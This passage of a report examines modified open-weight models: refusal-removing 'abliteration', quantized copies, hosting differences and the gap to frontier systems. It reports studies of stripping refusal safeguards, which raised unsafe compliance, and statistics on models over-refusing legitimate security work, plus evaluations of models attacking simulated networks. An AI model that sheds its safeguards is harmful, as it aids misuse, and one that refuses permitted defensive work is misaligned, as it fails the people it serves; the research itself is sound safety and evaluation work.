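|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Choice of a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both copies became more optimistic, wrote longer self-criticism and used fewer words expressing doubt. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. But Gemma didn't become less decisive. All four models gave nearly the same bets when asked again, so stated confidence was a poor guide to how firmly a model held to a decision.

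Each original and its copy received the same prompt and the same analysts' reports, and ran at full precision in the same software. One uploader had made both abliterated copies. A rising market can't explain the optimism, because both models in each pair were tested on the same market and the gap persisted in falling weeks. A reduced ability to follow instructions is also an unlikely cause, since every answer had the required format and the Qwen copy matched its original on the other checks. Fafuła discarded all the Gemma copy's runs and repeated them after finding that an outdated chat template had garbled its instructions.

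The design lacks a useful control in which the weights are changed randomly by the same amount. Kaya found in experiments with quantization that random changes can also shift behaviour, and with only two model families, there is a 50% chance that random shifts would go in the same direction. The result on optimism is the strongest because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, whereas the list of doubt words came afterwards. The study covers a single task in Polish, so it doesn't establish that the copies would be more optimistic about a medical diagnosis or a building project.

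### Willing but not able

Removing refusal makes a model attempt more requests, but it can still fail at them. If r is the share of requests that a model refuses and a is its success rate on those it attempts, its overall success rate is

S = (1 − r) × a

Abliteration lowers r, but it adds no knowledge or skill that would raise a.

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori et al., 2026) measured both quantities in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers asked the models to add a common database flaw to safe Python programs, because developers of security scanners need examples of flawed code.

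| Parameters | Programs | Refused before removal | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion | Short | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

On longer programs, the original 7-billion-parameter model attempted 26.7% of the requests and succeeded on 21.7% of all requests, or about 81% of its attempts. Its 90.0% success rate after refusal was removed therefore mostly reflects existing skill that refusal had hidden. The smallest model had hardly refused anything, and removal gave it no advantage. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The requested flaw is simple and well known, so the larger models' high success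 rates are weak evidence of how they would handle requests that need rare knowledge.

A model that doesn't know an answer may invent one instead of declining. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested this in unmodified models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined to answer for about 31% and gave false descriptions for 30.0%, while Gemma declined for about 3% and gave false descriptions for 58.7%. Abliteration could push a model towards Gemma's pattern if it also makes the model less likely to decline when it lacks knowledge, but this comparison does not test that.

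### What security researchers gain

Security researchers have a strong, legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, because defending a system often involves studying attacks on it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The models refused requests that mentioned authorization more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%).

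Complaints have continued with newer models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on Cisco's security blog, argues that increasingly restrictive frontier models hamper the response to attacks in progress. AI companies now offer vetted users fewer restrictions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduces refusals by its automatic filters for approved defenders, and that in November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to its restricted Mythos Preview model.

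Researchers told InternetUA (*Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026) that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some teams have moved to local open-weight models, which also lets them keep details of undisclosed vulnerabilities on their own machines.

Two studies tested whether copies with refusal removed do better at authorized security work. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) used 30 small tasks, such as locating a flaw and writing a report on it. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) used newer models and two harder benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which are built on real vulnerabilities.

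| Study | Model | Original succeeded | Modified copy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| David and Gervais | Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| David and Gervais | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| David and Gervais | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Zabihi and Pelaseyed, CVE-Bench | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.8% | 17.9% |
| Zabihi and Pelaseyed, CyberGym | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.2% | 15.8% |
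| Zabihi and Pelaseyed, CVE-Bench | GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Zabihi and Pelaseyed, CyberGym | GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.3% | 30.0% |

Fewer refusals don't seem to explain the cases where the copies did better. The original Gemma 4 31B never refused a task, and both Gemma copies also did better at ordinary programming, so their makers may have changed more than refusal. The Llama copy failed mainly because it could no longer use its tools properly. David and Gervais classed 124 of its 150 runs as tool failures, compared with 35 of the original's runs.

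Of the newer study's four main comparisons, only the GLM copy's gain on CyberGym is statistically significant, and a different result on a single task would make it insignificant. On the same 120 tasks, commercially hosted versions of the two GLM models showed the original doing better, with 69 successes to the modified model's 56. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked at 41 cases in which only the modified copy had succeeded. AI reviewers found no refusals by the original in these cases, but they read only excerpts and may have missed some.

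Removing refusal can also increase unwanted help much more than useful help. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusal raised a model's score on security tasks from 0.46 to 0.50 and its compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47. If an agent has access to real systems, this is a reason to enforce its permissions in the surrounding software.

A security team that keeps getting needless refusals can first try an unmodified open-weight model. In the student competition, unmodified Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model still refuses necessary work, an abliterated copy may help, but the team needs to compare the two on its own tasks.

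## Testing a modified copy against its original

A developer's test results apply to the original weights, run with particular software and settings. Whether they also apply to a modified copy depends on what counts as the same model. People use at least four standards: the same weights, the same output text, the same test scores or the same pattern of errors.

### Four standards for "the same model"

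The same-weights standard is the easiest to check, by comparing the hashes of the two files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. Every quantized, merged or edited copy fails this test, however well it works.

An 8-bit copy gives a different answer under each of the other three. The table shows the results for 8-bit copies in Kaya's test, which made 562 harmful requests and supplied the opening of a compliant reply.

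| 8-bit copy compared with its original | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with identical text | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Prompts whose judgment changed (churn) | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in the rate of harmful replies | +0.7 points | −1.2 | −1.2 |

These models produce different text, but none of the score changes in the last row differs significantly from zero. Measured by churn, the difference between the models is smaller than their text suggests and larger than their scores suggest.

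Requiring identical text is too strict for most purposes, because a single changed synonym fails the test. Requiring an identical error pattern can also be too strict, because the original may not repeat its own pattern from one run to the next. The table comes from runs without random sampling, in which the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B reproduced their own text exactly. When Kaya turned sampling on, two runs of the same full-precision weights received different judgments on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

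A fairer standard is that the copy's answers should differ from the original's no more often than the original's own answers differ between runs, at the settings people will use. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B met this standard on this test, where its answers differed from the original's on 19.4% of prompts. But it complied with clearly fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, so a copy can count as the same model on one task and not on another.

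### A paired comparison

A sound comparison gives both versions the same prompts and applies McNemar's test to the results that changed. If the modification has no overall effect, each changed result is equally likely to go either way. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, 101 of Kaya's 562 judgments changed, 68 towards harmful and 33 away from it, a net shift towards harmful of (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

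The number of prompts needed depends on the churn c and on the smallest shift d worth detecting:

n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² / d²

Here 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With 10% churn and a 5-point shift, the formula gives (0.620 + 0.262)² / 0.0025, or about 310 prompts.

| Churn | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | Prompts to detect a 2-point shift |
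|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 980 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 625 | 3,920 |

Testing both versions on the same prompts saves a lot of work. With different prompts for each, a tester would need about 1,090 per version to tell a 20% rate from a 25% one. But a paired test requires the original's result on every prompt, and developers usually publish only averages, so someone has to run the original again. Anyone who made a 4-bit copy because the 62-gigabyte original didn't fit on a laptop will have to rent a machine to do this. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr recommend in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) that researchers publish per-prompt scores for this reason.

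An 8-bit copy is a good control because it goes through the same conversion and runs in the same software as the 4-bit copy, but its weights barely change. If its results shift as much as the 4-bit copy's, the test set-up is the more likely cause. Controls can also produce false alarms. One of Kaya's 8-bit Llama files complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than the original, which would have been significant if it were the only comparison. But it was one of four, and four tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The result was not significant after correcting for this.

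An AI judge needs checking against human labels, ideally where the labels matter most. Without seeing which copy wrote which reply, Kaya labelled all 250 pairs where the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each group where it had given them the same label. The judge agreed with the human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. It found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, compared with 38% based on the human labels. One weakness is that only 25 pairs represented the 393 prompts where the judge had found no harm in either reply, so each of those labels counted almost 16 times. Labelling more of that group would have reduced the uncertainty.

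Tests also have to let replies finish. Kaya's judge disagreed with the human labels on 28% of the replies cut off by the length limit, compared with 13% of the complete ones. Some faults appear only when a reply should stop. An MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B wrote the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts. The fault persisted after Kaya expanded the weights back to 16 bits, so it came from the rounded values rather than the 4-bit software.

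When testing agents, testers need to count tool-call errors separately from finished tasks, because invalid calls can double while the task score stays flat, as happened on τ²-bench. Valid calls can also come at the wrong time, and this timing differs clearly between companies that host the same model.

### The same weights on different hosts

A host can run the original weights and still get different results, because its software puts each message into the chat template, chooses the sampling settings and extracts tool calls from the model's text. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts of the company's Kimi models on 4,000 requests. The table shows some of its November 2025 results for Kimi K2 0905. The timing score measures how closely a host agrees with the official service on when to call a tool, and it falls if the host misses calls or makes extra ones.

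| Host | Timing score | Tool calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | about 84% against itself | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Together called tools at about the right times, but 355 of its 1,266 calls were invalid. Groq made only valid calls, but it differed from the official service on when to call tools by much more than chance would explain. Moonshot accepts any timing score above 80% because repeated runs of its own service don't match perfectly. The same reasoning justifies using an 8-bit control. The hosts may have fixed these faults since then. Moonshot also competes with them for customers and treats its own service's results as correct.

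vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a blog post from the makers of a widely used serving program, traces such a gap to its causes. Kimi K2's public weights made 218 valid tool calls in vLLM on this test, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The program had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, so the model often just continued the user's text. It had also turned empty messages into stray characters and discarded calls whose labels were in a slightly different format. Fixing the template problems raised the count to about 1,000 without changing a weight. Some of the remaining invalid calls named tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks those with a separate component, so its perfect format score partly measures software that nobody gets with the download.

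In a more tightly controlled test of how software affects results, Pape and colleagues ran five models in five serving programs and a reference program, with the same prompts, the same graphics card and no random sampling. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for local use. Ollama had added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalized repeated words by default. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The penalty may have lowered the score so much because working through a calculation means repeating numbers and terms. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points depending on the program.

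Those are the extreme cases, and Qwen3-30B's scores on the same mathematics problems differed by less than 0.1 points across the programs. Correcting the defaults removes most of the largest gaps, but smaller ones remain because programs add numbers in different orders and break ties differently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changing only a program's attention code altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

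Hosts can also offer different services under the same model name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found differences in context length, and the French government's model-comparison platform warns in *compar:IA* (2026) that some hosts may serve quantized versions without disclosing it. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, began scoring hosts against the official weights, which it runs on its own machines so that no host is compared with a competitor's service. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, one part of the test has 25 questions about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents, each asked 25 times, which can expose hosts that cut long inputs short.

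### Does a host serve the model it names?

A customer who sees only text can still test statistically for a swapped model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the named model on their own machine and calculate how surprising it finds each token of the host's replies. For each reply they compute

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / typical spread

The test first sets the temperature to the value that brings the average z closest to zero, because an honest host may use different sampling settings, which shift the scores of all its replies together. But if a cheaper model answers a tenth of the requests, a few replies have very high scores. The test counts replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host's settings would produce.

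The test used 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 honest hosts. When 10% of the replies came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release when replies were long.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a host uses full precision. Mei and colleagues deliberately count some 4-bit versions as legitimate. The eight hosts they identified as serving 4-bit floating-point weights nearly always passed on short replies. On long replies, the three serving Qwen still passed, but the five serving Gemma triggered alarms 2% to 53% of the time.

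The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs no copy of the weights, so it also works on closed models. It repeatedly prompts a service to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the test compares the service's choices with those of a trusted service. An audit takes 250 requests and costs at most five cents. However, the test can flag a changed system prompt as well as a swapped model, and a dishonest host that recognized the questions could evade it by sending only those to the real model.

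### Lineage records, and a finding that came from the quantizer

To compare a copy with its original, a tester has to know which original it came from, and many uploaders don't say. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models because Hugging Face's records often lacked them. Even model size was readily available for only 23.6% of the models in their larger dataset.

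A correct parent tag may not show which version of the parent a copy came from. Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's chat template without renaming the repository, so a copy made before the fix could still have the old template despite naming the right parent. An outdated template garbled the first run of the edited Gemma model in the stock-decision study. Fafuła found the problem by hashing the files of each original and copy and checking whether both received exactly the same tokens. A lineage record would be more useful if it included the original's hash, the conversion software and its settings.

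To isolate the effect of an edit, a tester has to leave both versions at full precision or quantize both with the same software and settings. Another flaw in Fafuła's pilot was that it compared an original with its abliterated copy in 4-bit floating point after different software had quantized each one, so the results mixed the effects of the edit and the rounding. At full precision, the Gemma copy made more low-confidence decisions than its original, whereas in the pilot the copy's low-confidence decisions had disappeared. In the clean runs, only 5% to 9% of decisions varied over five attempts, compared with 45% in the pilot. The edited models did still use fewer words of doubt than their originals.

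### Who can afford which tests

Hashing files and comparing templates take almost no time or computing power, and a hobbyist can run a paired refusal test if the model is small. Kaya ran the whole study, with dozens of altered copies of three models, on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory in about 108 hours. A single comparison on 310 prompts would take a small fraction of that time.

Tests with long answers take much more computing time. Li and colleagues needed 23 to 86 GPU-hours for a full evaluation of one quantized reasoning model, or up to three and a half days on a single data-centre GPU. If per-prompt results for the original model haven't been published, testing it takes the same time again. Moonshot's full set of host checks, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A hosting company can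 manage that, but most of its customers can't.

A quicker option, which takes minutes, is to compare the two versions' next-token probabilities on text the original wrote. In Li and colleagues' tests, this ranked 82% of 44 pairs of copies in the same order as their full accuracy did. It suits someone choosing among several quantized files, but it can miss endless loops and changes in refusal, so they would still need to test the file they pick with long answers and refusal prompts. The uploader is best placed to run the longer tests, because one set of published per-prompt results would serve everyone who downloads the file.

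## The distance to frontier systems

A good copy of an open-weight model can match the original and still be much weaker than a frontier system. Researchers measure the gap between open-weight models and frontier systems in months, index points or the share of tasks solved, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same two models.

### Months, points and success rates

To express the gap in months, researchers find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American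 open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Days of lag don't convert to points at a fixed rate. Fable 5.2's 31-point lead over Kimi corresponds to 93 days, while Kimi's 14-point lead over Ergo corresponds to 84. Each day of lag corresponds to more points when the frontier advances quickly. A lag also grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, even if the existing model doesn't change. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it later fell another 29 days behind.

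Neither number tells a user how often the weaker model will fail. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a formula from exam research that links a capability score to success on individual tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales capability so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

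The effect on success rates depends on how often DeepSeek already solves the task, so the same difference in capability can look large on one test and small on another. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 58% of the time. If DeepSeek already succeeds 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than one percentage point.

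### Estimates from two months to ten

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain. The plausible range was 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, then a leading open-weight model, and 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

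The gap looks larger when the test questions are secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each, usually 5 points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on closely similar material.

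The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and frontier systems depends heavily on the choice of tests. The model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old, on the suite that CAISI had fixed before seeing any results. The table gives some of CAISI's scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
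|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Two of the three large gaps are on tests that CAISI describes as held out, which fits the suspicion about training data. But GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so a gap could hardly show there. The largest gap is on hacking challenges drawn from an existing teaching platform, and DeepSeek's score there is an estimate from only some of the tasks. The size of the gap seems to depend both on whether a test is held out and on how hard it is, and these results don't separate the two effects.

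When Artificial Analysis changed its main index in October, the apparent gap between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, grew from 3 points to 12. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on the old version, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60% of the new version on private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Astra rose to 57 and Kimi fell to 46.

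The new index also contains different tasks. Kimi was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. If the index is a simple weighted average, those two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus. Both are new to the index, so some of the wider gap probably comes from harder tasks.

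In October, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best downloadable model scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. A month after the weights came out, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points, so this one release had more than halved it.

The gap shrank up to the end of 2024, but these figures don't make clear whether it is still closing. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, rescales each era's tests so that the best result is 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3 later came within two points of GPT-4o. Since then, the average lag in Epoch's data has grown from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks also found a widening gap. In Raschka's data, however, the lag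 at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Ergo was 175 days behind.

Extrapolating such a series is risky. In the blog post *Prediction*, Dborin, the founder of an AI company, forecast that a frontier-level open-weight model would arrive on December 3, 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. All these lags also cover only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

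### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

Government testers have measured the gap most closely in hacking, where they can compare short exercises with multi-step attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

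The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and it finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

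DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance dropped even more on the long attack. It matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

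A month later, Kimi K3 got further and was able to complete the whole attack, but not reliably. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if two models were equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as one success versus seven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

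In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure full capability, so these figures compare models rather than the services ordinary customers get.

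Later results show about the same lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind frontier systems on an index of hacking tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out, and neither model completed the hardest network.

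### Different gaps for different work

The gap also varies widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. The table gives the best closed and open-weight results on four tests that Artificial Analysis ran in October 2026.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 46% | 28% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 72% | 45% |
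| Terminal-Bench-Science (research carried out by an agent) | 63% | 34% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 68% | 37% |

On a fifth test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% and beat every closed model. Agents in this test do jobs by typing commands, so the result suggests that open-weight models can use tools well. They fall behind when the work is also unfamiliar or has to be right throughout. An attempt at FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any essential check, and a Terminal-Bench-Science task counts only if the solution passes every test. Under such rules, a model that makes mistakes slightly more often fails many more tasks.

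An open-weight model can be much closer to the frontier in one field than in another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on FrontierCode, where it scored 28%, about three-fifths of the leader's score. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 13%, about a fifth of the leader's score, and most other open-weight models scored below 10%. Its coding results therefore give a company little reason to expect it to handle a laboratory's data analysis.

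Open-weight models lag in visual reasoning by a similar amount as in hacking. When Epoch tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months. Frontier scores on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean a large difference in success.

With long documents, the difference depends heavily on where the model runs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a context of a million tokens, but a model on a home computer has to fit its attention cache in the same memory as its weights. If a model has 48 layers and each stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, the cache takes about 0.2 megabytes per token, or 25 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. On a 24-gigabyte card with 17 gigabytes taken up by weights, only about 35,000 tokens fit. Quantizing the cache makes room for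 more, and models that replace part of it with a fixed-size memory need less space. Even so, a local copy may have to work from excerpts of a file that a frontier system can read in full.

### From the frontier to one graphics card

Most people who run a model at home can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro and need a different, much smaller model. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", or roughly three trillion parameters, which would take about 1,500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. A large consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill nearly fifty 32-gigabyte cards.

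Even a 31-billion-parameter model is too big for one card at full precision, so the largest model that fits is normally quantized. Choosing a smaller model to avoid quantization is usually worse than quantizing a larger one. In the long reasoning tests by Li and colleagues, the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.3%, while Qwen3.5-9B, which needs slightly more memory at full precision, scored 74.2%. The larger model is also newer, which accounts for part of its lead.

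In Epoch's figures from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and a hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 144.9. The gap between the best open-weight model and one of a size that can fit on a single GPU was thus about as large as the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, ten months before that Qwen model appeared. This roughly agrees with Epoch's finding in August 2025 that models for consumer GPUs match the frontier of at most a year earlier.

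| Step | Measured change |
|---|---|
| Frontier system to best open-weight model | −8 points on Epoch AI's index in May 2026; −12 points on Artificial Analysis's in October |
| Best open-weight model to one with 35 billion parameters | −7 points on Epoch AI's index |
| Full precision to a good 4-bit copy | −1 point on long reasoning; up to a tenth fewer long coding tasks solved |
| Original to fine-tuned or merged variant | From about +1 point to losses of more than 10 on general tests; sometimes large gains on one job |

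Careful 4-bit quantization causes only a small loss in capability. The two results for Qwen3.8-27B in the table correspond to odds of success about 7% lower on long reasoning and 15% lower on coding. By comparison, GPT-5.5's odds of success on PortBench were 4.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If a local model disappoints, the cause is therefore more likely to be its size than its quantization, unless it is a 3-bit copy or the conversion went wrong.

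The last step is the least predictable because it depends on how someone modified the weights. Merges ranged from the small gains that Hitit and colleagues measured to the collapses that Lee and colleagues found. A model fine-tuned for a single job can outperform a frontier model at that job, as the transport kiosk model did. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, where such specialization is useful.

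These losses can't be added into one figure for the whole distance, because they come from different tests and use different units. A point on Epoch's index, for example, is not a percentage point on a reasoning exam. Even in the same units the sum would be wrong, because a model can lose a task only once. Suppose a frontier system solves 80 of 100 tasks and a small model solves 40. If quantization makes any model fail a tenth of the tasks it used to solve, the frontier model would lose 8 tasks but the small one would lose only 4.

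The steps also affect one another, which can make the total loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding takes away a larger share of a small model's ability, so a loss measured on a large model understates the loss on a small one. An agent that already makes many mistakes may also be unable to tolerate the extra ones that rounding adds. Measuring the full distance for a particular job requires running the finished copy and the frontier system on the same tasks.

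### Giving both sides the same tools

Defenders of open-weight models call such comparisons unfair because a frontier system comes with tools and an agent program, and a downloaded file doesn't. They argue that much of the gap would disappear if the open-weight model had them too.

Several of the tests above gave every model the same agent program and tools, so most of the measured distance comes from the models themselves. Artificial Analysis ran every model on FrontierCode and CritPt in its own agent program, and on CritPt every model could run code. The best closed models still led by 18 points on FrontierCode and 27 on CritPt. CAISI also gave all models the same agent program and token budgets, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight months behind the frontier.

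The same test setup can still suit one model better than another. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. Faulty hosting can reduce performance more, as when Kimi K2 lost most of its valid tool calls because a marker was missing from the chat template. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek's weights itself on cloud GPUs and reproducing the developer's score on a science test. A closed model tested in somebody else's agent program also loses whatever its own company's program would have added.

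Better tools can make a local copy good enough for a job without bringing it any closer to the frontier. On τ²-bench, a program that checked each tool call more than made up for the performance the 4-bit Gemma agent had lost to rounding. The test did not include a frontier model, which might also have gained from the checker.

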